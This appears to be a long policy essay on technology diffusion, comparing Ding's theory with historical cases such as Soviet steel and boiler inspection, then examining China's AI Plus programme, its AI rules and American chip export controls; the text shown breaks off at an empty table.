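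The Soviet Union's five-year lead may be exaggerated. Yamaguchi, Nakashima and Sawai's *Change and Development of Continuous Casting Technology* dates Japan's first continuous caster to 1955. A five-year lead would put the Soviet start at about 1950, when the process was still largely experimental. Even if the two countries started together, Japan was using the process more than five times as intensively 25 years later.

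Freeman (1995), in *The 'National System of Innovation' in Historical Perspective*, returned to the comparison between Japan and the Soviet Union. In the 1970s the Soviet Union spent about 4 percent of its national income on research and Japan about 2.5 percent. But more than 70 percent of Soviet research was for military and space purposes, compared with less than 2 percent in Japan. Japanese companies carried out and paid for about two thirds of their country's research, while Soviet enterprises accounted for less than a tenth of theirs. Most Soviet researchers worked in institutes with weak links to factories. A factory manager who stopped production to install new equipment also risked missing the output target.

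Soviet records of inventions in use support the same conclusion. Martens (1991), in *Measuring Soviet Performance in Industrial Innovation*, found that universities and polytechnics supplied only about 3 percent of the inventions used in two samples of production facilities. Exchanges between regions fell from about 55 percent of the exchanges he identified in the 1960s to about 40 percent in the 1970s. Soviet industry also had trouble absorbing foreign technology and spreading it beyond showcase sites, according to *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of technology transfer and American export controls.

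Energy prices probably explain part of the difference in steel. Japan imported almost all its oil, so the price shocks of the 1970s gave its steelmakers a strong reason to save energy. The Soviet Union heavily subsidised energy across the Eastern Bloc, as Kaiser recounts in *Going global*. Eastern European mills were slow to adopt continuous casting and oxygen steelmaking, the other major new process, and so used far more energy per tonne and contributed more to acid rain. The steel comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of institutions. Slow adoption can also do harm when the new process is cleaner or safer than the old one.

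The Soviet Union's slow adoption of new technology extended beyond steel. Ding's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, cites a comparison of nine areas of technology that ranked the Soviet Union first among the countries studied for pioneering innovations and last for adopting them. In 1969 the CIA judged that the average technology in use in every major Soviet industry was below American and Western European standards. Many American observers had nevertheless seen the country as a rising technological power. They were impressed by Sputnik, by Soviet research spending and by the number of science PhDs the country produced, which was about twice the American figure.

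### Ding's three contests

The Soviet Union never overtook the United States, so its failure is only indirect evidence about what lets one great power overtake another. For more direct evidence, Ding's book compares the leading economies in each of three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a review roundtable in which a group of scholars discussed these cases with him.

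In Ding's account, Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers who could put machinery to work in many industries. Mechanics' institutes held evening classes, and trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the second industrial revolution, Germany had the most celebrated chemists and dominated the chemical industry. The United States overtook Britain in productivity and stayed ahead of Germany by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, and by applying basic chemical processes across many industries. In the third, Japanese companies led in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

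Ding considers "skill infrastructure" the most important institution. He uses the term for the education and training systems that widen the pool of engineers able to work with a particular general-purpose technology, such as night lectures in industrial Britain and computer science degrees in the late twentieth century. He also tested, in a wider set of countries, the link between software engineering training and the spread of computers, so his argument does not rest only on three contests.

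Freeman saw Japan as a model of a country that absorbs technology well, while Ding sees it as a country that failed to spread the technology that mattered. They can both be right. Japanese manufacturers were very good at adopting new production processes, but computers did not change Japan's service industries deeply enough, according to Ding's argument as summarised by Seow, a historian in the roundtable. If so, diffusion capacity depends partly on the technology. Comin and colleagues' finding that usage lags are highly correlated across technologies does not rule this out, because their sample ran from very poor to very rich countries and could easily hide differences among the rich.

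### Measuring China's diffusion capacity

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) applies the lesson of the Soviet Union to China. His main evidence, which he also gave the Senate, comes from splitting the 2020 Global Innovation Index into measures of innovation and diffusion. China ranked on average about 33 places lower on diffusion than on innovation. The United States ranked 15 places lower, so it also has a deficit by this measure.

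The choice of indicators may explain part of both deficits. Two of the innovation indicators measure the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. Big countries do well on these because they have more universities and firms to choose from. They have no such advantage on an indicator such as the strength of links between businesses and universities. This bias would exaggerate China's deficit, but would not by itself explain why it is more than twice as large as the American one.

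Ding gave the Senate more direct measures, all from before ChatGPT's release. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over double the Chinese share. Ding also counted the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, his test for whether a university could train ordinary AI engineers. In 2020 and 2021, there were 159 in the United States and 29 in China.

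Curtis (2026), in *Beyond the Frontier*, accepts Ding's theory but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about China, focusing on infrastructure rather than skills. He sees China's five-year plans, and the ports, power lines and data networks it builds abroad through the Belt and Road Initiative, as a system for spreading technology that the United States cannot match. Curtis is right that AI needs electricity and data centres before it can spread, but a new port does little to help a clinic use a model well. China's current programme for AI adoption, the subject of the next section, is a more direct test of its ability to spread AI than infrastructure or an index from 2020.

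### Objections and replies

Drezner, a scholar of international politics, objects that the theory is useful only in hindsight, because a government cannot prepare for a general-purpose technology unless it can recognise one in advance. Green energy, for example, might turn out to matter more than AI, and would probably need different institutions. Ding replied that researchers have begun to identify such technologies early, for instance by counting how many classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. The objection is weaker for AI, which people already use in many industries, than for technologies still in the laboratory.

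Drezner also doubts that any politician would act on a theory whose rewards come decades later. Ding pointed to the workforce programmes in America's 2022 CHIPS and Science Act as the right kind of long-term investment. He added that leaders can at least use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would join the American pool of AI engineers. He said that putting the theory into practice was the politicians' job. Drezner's doubt applies equally to safety, since an inspector hired today may prevent an accident that would have happened under a later government.

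Wei and Solingen question the mechanism. They ask how to identify effective training systems before the results are in, because otherwise one risks calling a country's institutions effective simply because the technology spread. Ding conceded that he had not specified this, but answered that the form of skill infrastructure has changed over time while its function has stayed the same. That answer does not solve the problem for a government, which cannot wait 30 years to find out whether its colleges will perform that function.

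They also ask about politics, including groups that block a technology, and cite the Trump administration's efforts against renewable energy as an example. Ding suggested that diffusion has weak political support because its benefits are spread across many industries, whereas support for a leading industry creates fewer, more concentrated winners. His reply does not address their question of whether AI might replace workers so quickly that it drives its own diffusion. In that case, a broad supply of trained engineers would matter less than it did for electricity or computers, and Ding's historical cases would be a poorer guide.

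Kang gave a simpler explanation, that Japan never overtook the United States because it had far fewer people. China has four times the American population, so it could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the American output per person. Ding replied that he measures power by a combination of economic size and efficiency, and that Japan's challenge was real. He said that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent.

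Those two figures cannot be based on the same prices. A country with half of America's population and 85 percent of its output per person has an economy about 43 percent as large. The higher total probably reflects the strong yen of the time. Population therefore explains more of why Japan's economy never matched America's in size than Ding allows in his reply, though it does not explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up. Kang attributes the stagnation to complacency and a lack of economic reform. He also notes that Ding, in his own book, attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to productivity. China was so far behind the frontier that it must have achieved much of that productivity growth by adopting technology from elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with a severe and permanent diffusion deficit.

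### How long an army takes to re-equip

In about 1840 the Prussian army began to adopt the needle gun, a rifle that soldiers loaded from the rear and could reload lying down. Replacing the army's older muskets took 26 years. By then the rifle was well known, but in 1866 Prussia used it to defeat Austria, whose soldiers still loaded their rifles from the muzzle.

The case supports Ding's distinction between fielding a weapon first and equipping a whole army with it. It also suggests that a slow adopter can win if its opponent is slower. AI should spread through an army faster than rifles did, because gunsmiths had to make every rifle, whereas an army can copy software at almost no cost. Retraining officers and connecting old equipment will take much longer. Teaching soldiers when to distrust a system's output will also take much longer, so a period of wide but careless use is quite likely.

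### Boilers and the spread of safe practice

Seow asks whether diffusion capacity should include how people maintain and use a technology day to day. If so, a country that is good at adoption might also be good at safety. The steam boiler is a useful test of this idea because it was dangerous and nearly every industry used it.

At first, boilers spread much faster than the knowledge of how to run them safely. Munich Re, the parent company of an early American boiler insurer, reports that in the 1850s boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days. Many factory owners assumed their boilers would eventually explode and kill a worker or two. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,800 people, although federal law had required inspections of steamboat boilers since 1838.

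The remedy grew out of the sort of association that Ding credits with spreading technology. In 1857, young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, who worked with steam power formed the Polytechnic Club to discuss science and its everyday uses. Some of its members later founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866 and sold inspection and insurance together. Yearly premiums were between 1 and 1.5 percent of the insured value, according to *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. The founders based these rates on the cost of inspections as well as probable losses. Because the company had to pay when a boiler exploded, it had a reason to find faults before they caused an explosion.

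The inspectors' lessons then spread through the industry. The company drew up standards for boilers in 1888, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them, as Brennan relates in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, now called ASME, had published a code for testing boilers in 1884. But these rules were voluntary, and in 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117.

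After that disaster, Massachusetts enacted boiler rules. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* says the state set up the five-member board that wrote them, while ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* says the society did. Some manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements. ASME published a general code in 1915, and most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into law. When California's Industrial Accident Commission drafted boiler safety orders, it printed the ASME code with them. Its Los Angeles subcommittee included engineers, an electricity company, a boiler works, two insurers, the city's boiler inspector and a firemen's union.

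The organisations that helped people use steam power also spread safe practice, but only decades after the technology itself had spread, and voluntary standards were not enough. It is hard to say how many lives the code saved, because boilers were already improving as steel replaced wrought iron, and factories were beginning to replace their steam engines with electric motors. The best-supported claim is that engineers' societies and insurers gave lawmakers rules that already worked and people who could enforce them, which a government without such organisations would have had to develop from nothing.

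The advisory services that Ding recommends for small businesses may be an equivalent for AI. An adviser who helps a clinic install a system could also check whether doctors review its output and whether anyone records its mistakes. This would cost little extra, because the adviser is already there. But an agency with an adoption target may neglect these checks, much as Soviet managers neglected new equipment to meet output targets. A government that wants both adoption and safety checks would do well to set a separate target for inspections.

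The analogy has other weak points. A single inspection is worth less for an AI model than for a boiler, because a developer can change a model overnight, while a boiler changes little from month to month. Insurers also protect bystanders only if they must pay when bystanders are harmed. Boiler policies came to cover the owner's liability for deaths, injuries and damage to other people's property, and AI insurance would need clear liability law to have the same effect.

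Finally, boiler inspectors and advisers could assume that almost all owners wanted to prevent explosions. Most hospitals and factories that adopt AI also want to use it safely, but someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack does not, and will not invite an adviser in.

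## China's AI Plus programme and its rules for deployed systems

China is the clearest case of a government competing on adoption. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, which Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, took as a sign that Beijing was preoccupied with breakthroughs. The newer programme, AI Plus, sets targets for adoption. Beijing is still pursuing frontier models as well, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) calls this a "dual-track approach".

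### Targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035

In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, told ministries and provinces to work AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have "fully entered" a new stage of economic and social development built on AI.

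The State Council did not say what the 70 percent is a share of. Its examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones, computers, cars and wearables, so people could meet much of the target by replacing their phones. Manufacturers shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

Eight government bodies followed in December 2025 with a plan for factories, the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027, they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, and they want 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical uses that other firms can copy, and 1,000 companies to serve as benchmarks.

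Parts of this plan resemble what Ding recommends. It calls for teams of experts to visit industrial parks, and the ministries want more service companies that "understand AI and know industry". Local governments can give firms vouchers for computing power and models. But the numerical targets are mostly for what suppliers produce, so a ministry could announce a thousand agents even if few factories used them. Soviet institutes similarly produced inventions that factories ignored.

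### From Beijing to a car factory in Liuzhou

Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard have studied how central government targets lead factories to install machines. The HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises their April 2026 working paper, and Chen explains the argument in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*.

The central government names a priority, and local governments turn it into their own mandates. More than 2,000 government guidance funds then buy shares in companies that apply AI, which is why Chen and Rithmire call China an "investor-state". Large manufacturers give the new companies customers and a place to try out their products. The domestic market is big enough for a product to become cheap before anyone exports it.

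The government of Liuzhou, a car-making city in the southern region of Guangxi, invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH, a Shenzhen company that makes humanoid robots. UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its 1,000th that December. According to the newsletter Tech Buzz China, the city also paid for a centre where UBTECH collects training data, and a local car factory lets the company train robots on its workshop floor.

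The case is better evidence that China is producing humanoid robots than that it is using them. Robots in training do little useful work yet, and Tech Buzz China suspects some "round-tripping", in which money from public investors comes back to the company as sales. The think tank MERICS estimates that the cost of Chinese humanoids would have to fall by at least half for them to be commercially viable. The South China Morning Post reported that China's planning agency warned of a possible investment bubble in November 2025, with more than 150 companies making humanoids.

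Chen thinks the robot industry could repeat the history of solar panels and electric cars, in which local governments rushed to invest, prices collapsed and China exported the surplus. He expects any correction to come as a political signal from national leaders, at a time outsiders would struggle to predict. Beijing could probably also stop a dangerous use of AI nationwide faster than most governments could, but a mayor with a mandate to increase adoption has little reason to warn of the danger before Beijing does.

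### How far AI has spread

Generative AI use has grown very quickly in China. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reported 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population, up from 17.6 percent a year earlier. By June 2026 there were more than 700 million, over 50 percent of the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The figures in both reports come from the China Internet Network Information Center, an official body.

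The official figures are far above Microsoft's estimate of 15.4 percent for China in 2025, which rests on limited records and may be too low. The official figures may be too high, but the error would have to be large to put China behind the United States. If the true number of users in June were a third lower than the official one, about 33 percent of Chinese people would be using AI, close to the 31.3 percent that Microsoft estimated for working-age Americans in the first quarter of 2026.

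Much of this use is light. In the official survey, 76 percent of users said they asked AI questions, and 32.5 percent used it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides, according to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026).

The figures for industry contradict each other. On 1 December, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cited the planning agency's figure of more than 80 percent for the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries. The same week, an industry ministry official said that just over 30 percent of manufacturers "above the designated size", meaning those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, had adopted AI. The lower figure is more useful because it refers to a known group of companies. Under the higher figure, an industry might count as penetrated once a few of its firms had tried AI in one department.

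A metal factory in Qingdao shows why AI adoption is not higher. The factory makes washing machine panels and bought an AI programming system to reduce defects. In Xinhua's *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026), its manager says the system saves more than 3 million yuan a year and shortens development of new orders by about a week. But a team of 80 people first spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings. At 100,000 yuan a person, that work would have cost 8 million yuan, or more than two years of savings. The factory's share would be smaller if the supplier could spread the cost over other customers. A small workshop could not easily afford this preparation.

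Comparisons of AI adoption in China and the United States are inconclusive. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares several surveys. In a 2024 survey by the software company SAS, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones, but slightly more American organisations had fully implemented it. McKinsey found almost no difference in 2025, with 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. China had about 2 million factory robots in operation in 2024, against fewer than 400,000 in the United States, but many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use no AI.

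Ding's finding that China spreads technology poorly therefore needs revising, but the new evidence does not overturn it. He always made an exception for consumer technology such as mobile payments, and chatbots fit that exception. His case rested on businesses, especially small ones. He cited a 2020 report that fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun projects to base decisions on data. The ministry's 30 percent figure excludes the smallest manufacturers. The best evidence against him would be faster productivity growth across the economy, but so far there are only scattered results, such as the International Labour Organization's report of efficiency gains of 20 to 30 percent at some Chinese manufacturers.

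### Choice or shortage

China's emphasis on AI adoption may stem as much from a shortage of advanced chips as from a theory of growth. A country that cannot match American training compute has good reason to seek gains from smaller models adapted to particular industries. Chen agrees that American export controls have slowed the leading Chinese laboratories.

There is also evidence that China chose to focus on adoption. Beijing launched a similar campaign, Internet Plus, in 2015, seven years before the main chip controls, and China's huge manufacturing sector would make industrial AI attractive in any case. A chip shortage also hampers adoption, since factories and chatbots need compute for inference. Choice and the shortage probably both explain the focus on adoption, but their effects are hard to separate while the shortage lasts.

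China's AI computing power grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026). If Beijing prioritised adoption mainly because it lacked chips, it may put more effort into frontier models as chips become plentiful, and it would then need different safety rules from the ones it has now.

### What the rules cover

Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm. In practice it also includes political stability, which explains why China's oldest and strictest AI rules concern the content a system might show the public. The table shows whom each main instrument governs.

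| Instrument | Status | Whom or what it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | Binding since August 2023 | Services offered to the public |
| Labelling measures | Binding since September 2025 | Services, online platforms and users who post content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Voluntary, September 2025 | Models, services and users |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments | Binding since January 2026 | Network operators; general AI tasks for the state |
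| Management system for agents | Planned in the manufacturing plan | Industrial agents, and probably the firms that run them |

Under the 2023 measures, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests and lists 31 risks, mostly about political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and personal rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

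The filing thus tests a model's behaviour, but only when a company wants to offer a service, and it is a poor test of whether the model could help someone write malicious software. Companies had completed filing for 748 services by the end of 2025, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). Chen and Rithmire counted 1,177 registrations by early 2026 and found that state-linked bodies were behind nearly a quarter of them. Their total probably includes apps built on another company's filed model, which need only a simpler registration.

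The labelling measures require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a visible or audible mark and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata mark and warn their users about AI-generated material, and people who post such material must declare it. The measures are among the few Chinese AI rules that place a duty on ordinary users. They help against careless deception, but a determined forger can use an open-weight model that adds no marks.

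The Framework 2.0 comes closest to Western discussions of frontier risk. The Chinese standards committee TC260 led the work on it. It covers loss of human control over AI, misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and dangers from open-weight models. It also proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The last criterion suits a country that competes on adoption, because a mediocre model can do more damage than an excellent one if far more people use it. The framework is not legally binding on developers.

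The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendments also raised fines for network operators that fail to meet their existing security duties, but they created no new duty to test an AI model before release.

Rules for agents are at an earlier stage. In the manufacturing plan, the ministries promise to sort agents into categories and grades, and to "explore mechanisms" for registering them, verifying their identity and controlling their access to other systems. These controls would be useful because an agent that can stop a production line needs closer supervision than one that drafts emails. Draft rules for companion chatbots, which the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025, would require providers to remind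 users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over if a user talked of suicide.

### Tight for chatbots, loose for factories

Whether competition on adoption has tightened or loosened China's rules depends on which systems one looks at. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, then a loosening of AI policy until early 2025 as the government sought growth.

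The 2023 measures fit this account. A draft published that April would have held developers responsible for the truthfulness of their training data, which Ding considered a serious obstacle for models trained on text from the internet. The final version instead required developers to take effective measures to improve it. It also exempted organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan.

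The exemption matters more now than it did in 2023 because AI Plus promotes the kind of internal use that is exempt. A steelworks that uses a language model to schedule its furnaces does not have to file the model with the internet regulator. Ordinary laws on workplace safety and data still apply, as do rules for particular products such as medical devices and self-driving cars. But furnace inspectors may not know how language models fail.

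The exemption came two years before the State Council's AI Plus opinion, so competition on adoption did not create this division, though it has made the division more consequential. For 2026 to 2030, the planning agency gives priority to AI in mining, work at heights and disaster response, where lives could depend on how well a system works. At Mount Tai, a power company uses AI to look for 12 types of defect in drone photographs of its lines. The system found 31 hazards this year and spared workers some steep and dangerous climbs. To judge it as a safety system, one would also need to know how many defects it missed.

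The State Council asked for AI that is "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy" and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. It also asked officials to tolerate error when organisations try out new applications. Only the adoption goals have numbers and dates, so an official who has to choose between adoption and safety knows that adoption is the one Beijing can measure. The planning agency has since promised to strengthen AI regulation by 2030, and a target for independent tests or reported incidents would be a simple place to start.

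China's experience also bears on the claim that regulation slows adoption. The number of generative AI users nearly tripled in 18 months even though companies must test and file public chatbots, so a duty to test before launch is clearly compatible with very fast uptake. Ding argued that censorship and data rules held back cloud computing and could do the same to generative AI, and adoption might have been faster without the filing requirement. A rule designed for political control is also weak evidence of how much a good safety test would burden companies.

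### Jobs and unrest

Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks China's plan could go wrong in two ways. It could fall short because cities are short of money, compete wastefully with each other or run into technical limits, or it could succeed so well that it disrupts society faster than the government can respond. His main concern is young people who do everything expected of them, passing the university entrance exam and taking a prestigious science or engineering degree, but who may find at 22 that AI has transformed the field they chose at 18. Losing them would threaten the bargain that hard study leads to a good job, on which social stability partly depends.

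Singer adds that parts of the government see the danger. TC260's experts have discussed falling demand for labour, along with emotional dependence on AI companions and the possibility of models helping novices make biological weapons. The State Council's opinion has a short passage on assessing employment risks and steering innovation towards areas that create jobs.

Chen and Rithmire found little mention of job losses in AI Plus policy or by local officials, at a time when 13 to 20 percent of young people in cities were out of work. Chen offers two explanations. Chinese officials have seen technology as progress since the May Fourth Movement of 1919, so they look first at the jobs it will create. Also, the cities that lead in AI depend on migrant workers who lack a local *hukou*, the household registration that gives access to public services. If a robot replaces a migrant worker, the city's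 officials have no formal political responsibility for that person.

The second explanation fits factory workers better than the people Singer worries about. Chen himself expects AI to disrupt office work more than skilled trades, and many Chinese cities offer graduates a local *hukou* to attract them. Officials would find it harder to overlook unemployed graduates who are registered in their city. MERICS suggests a simpler reason for the silence, that Beijing knows the labour-market risks and thinks the gains from AI are worth them.

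Singer's argument is a forecast, and China's youth unemployment was high before AI could have had much effect on it. Chen says nobody yet has credible estimates of how many jobs AI creates and destroys, in China or elsewhere. Slow adoption by firms gives the government some time to find out, but it will have less time if AI Plus meets its targets.

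## American chip controls and what they restrict

American export rules are one cause of the chip shortage that may have pushed China towards adoption. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips companies may export and to whom. It has rewritten the rules repeatedly since 2022, and their stated purpose has shifted between denying China military technology and spreading American AI abroad. Most versions limit the number or speed of chips regardless of how the buyer uses them, so they affect both a country's ability to develop frontier models and its adoption of AI.

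### The first controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips, computers that contain them, chipmaking equipment and items for supercomputers, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The stated purpose was military, and when the Bureau tightened the rules a year later, it said they limited Beijing's ability to buy or make high-end chips critical for military advantage, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

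The 2022 rule was nearly a control on training. It covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed, and fast links matter most when thousands of chips work on one training run. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with a version for China that had slower links. In 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed criterion and relied on processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less processing power but fast memory, so it was poor at training and quite good at running finished models.

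The 2023 rules also required a licence to ship advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, even if the chips were going to another country (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). The rules did not stop a Chinese company from renting someone else's chips.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world through its AI diffusion rule. "Diffusion" here meant the spread of chips and models between countries, whereas Ding uses the word for the spread of a technology through an economy. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to the best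 American models and large clusters of chips.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could import chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Each country in the middle tier could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year were exempt, and approved data-centre operators could import more than the limit. A university or hospital in the middle tier could therefore have bought what it needed, while a company planning a very large cluster would have had to meet American security requirements.

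The Bureau also introduced a control on model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except those with open weights. Of the American chip rules, this one came closest to a frontier-focused strategy, because its strictest provisions applied to large clusters and the most capable models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The formal repeal came only in November 2026 and also removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By then the Commerce Department had also used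 its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw two released models for several weeks in June.

### Exporting American AI, including to China

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI. Groups of companies propose packages combining chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and the government supports those it chooses with finance and diplomacy. The stated aim is to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a new restriction but also describes the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology".

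The programme mostly promotes use abroad, which makes it less of a diffusion-centred strategy than it may appear. In Ding's theory, a clinic in Kenya that adopts American AI raises Kenya's productivity. The United States gains sales and influence, which are closer to the export profits that leading-sector theorists emphasise.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind the best, to approved customers in China. He presented the sales as good for American jobs and manufacturing. The chips had to pass through the United States for laboratory tests and would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such sales and began reviewing them case by case,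 according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

Sellers may ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as they ship to customers in the United States. This cap rises with American demand and is not tied to any amount of computing power that would be dangerous. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must also describe how the buyer will keep out remote military users, and must list remote customers in China and certain other countries. The policy has had less effect than these details suggest. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

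### Renting chips in another country

The Bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese laboratory that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a third country without breaking American export law, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of selling such access to Chinese firms.

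A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries. The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Bureau counts linked data centres as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing among them.

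The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the rule is meant to keep chips from supporting the "training or running" of advanced models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a person sees online. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.

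The rule's threshold is well below the frontier. It is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H200s reach the threshold. If each can perform 10¹⁵ training operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, together they would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion rule would have begun to control model weights. But 760 chips can serve many customers with a finished model, so the new rule is likely to restrict inference as well as training.

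The Bureau now also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporters report the shipments. The exemption supports the export programme by making it easier for American cloud companies to expand in these countries than for local competitors.

### The defence bill

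Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. The House had passed its version of the annual defence bill by October, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to add three measures on chips.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. To catch smuggling, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for chips abroad. The MATCH Act aims to slow China's own chip production by restricting sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. It would give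 allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their rules. Beijing has denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to a July report (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Why training and inference respond differently

Training a model takes a roughly fixed amount of computation. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so they need fast links. When the run ends, the developer can copy the model as often as it likes and use the chips for other work. Inference goes on for as long as people use the model. Little data needs to pass between separate inference tasks, and the number of tasks a country can handle at once depends on how many chips it has running.

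Suppose a country has 200,000 identical chips, half for training and half for inference. A training run takes 90 days on 100,000 chips, and each inference chip can run ten AI agents at once. If an export control halves the country's stock, the government can respond in several ways.

| Stock of chips | Chips for training | Length of one run | Chips for inference | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
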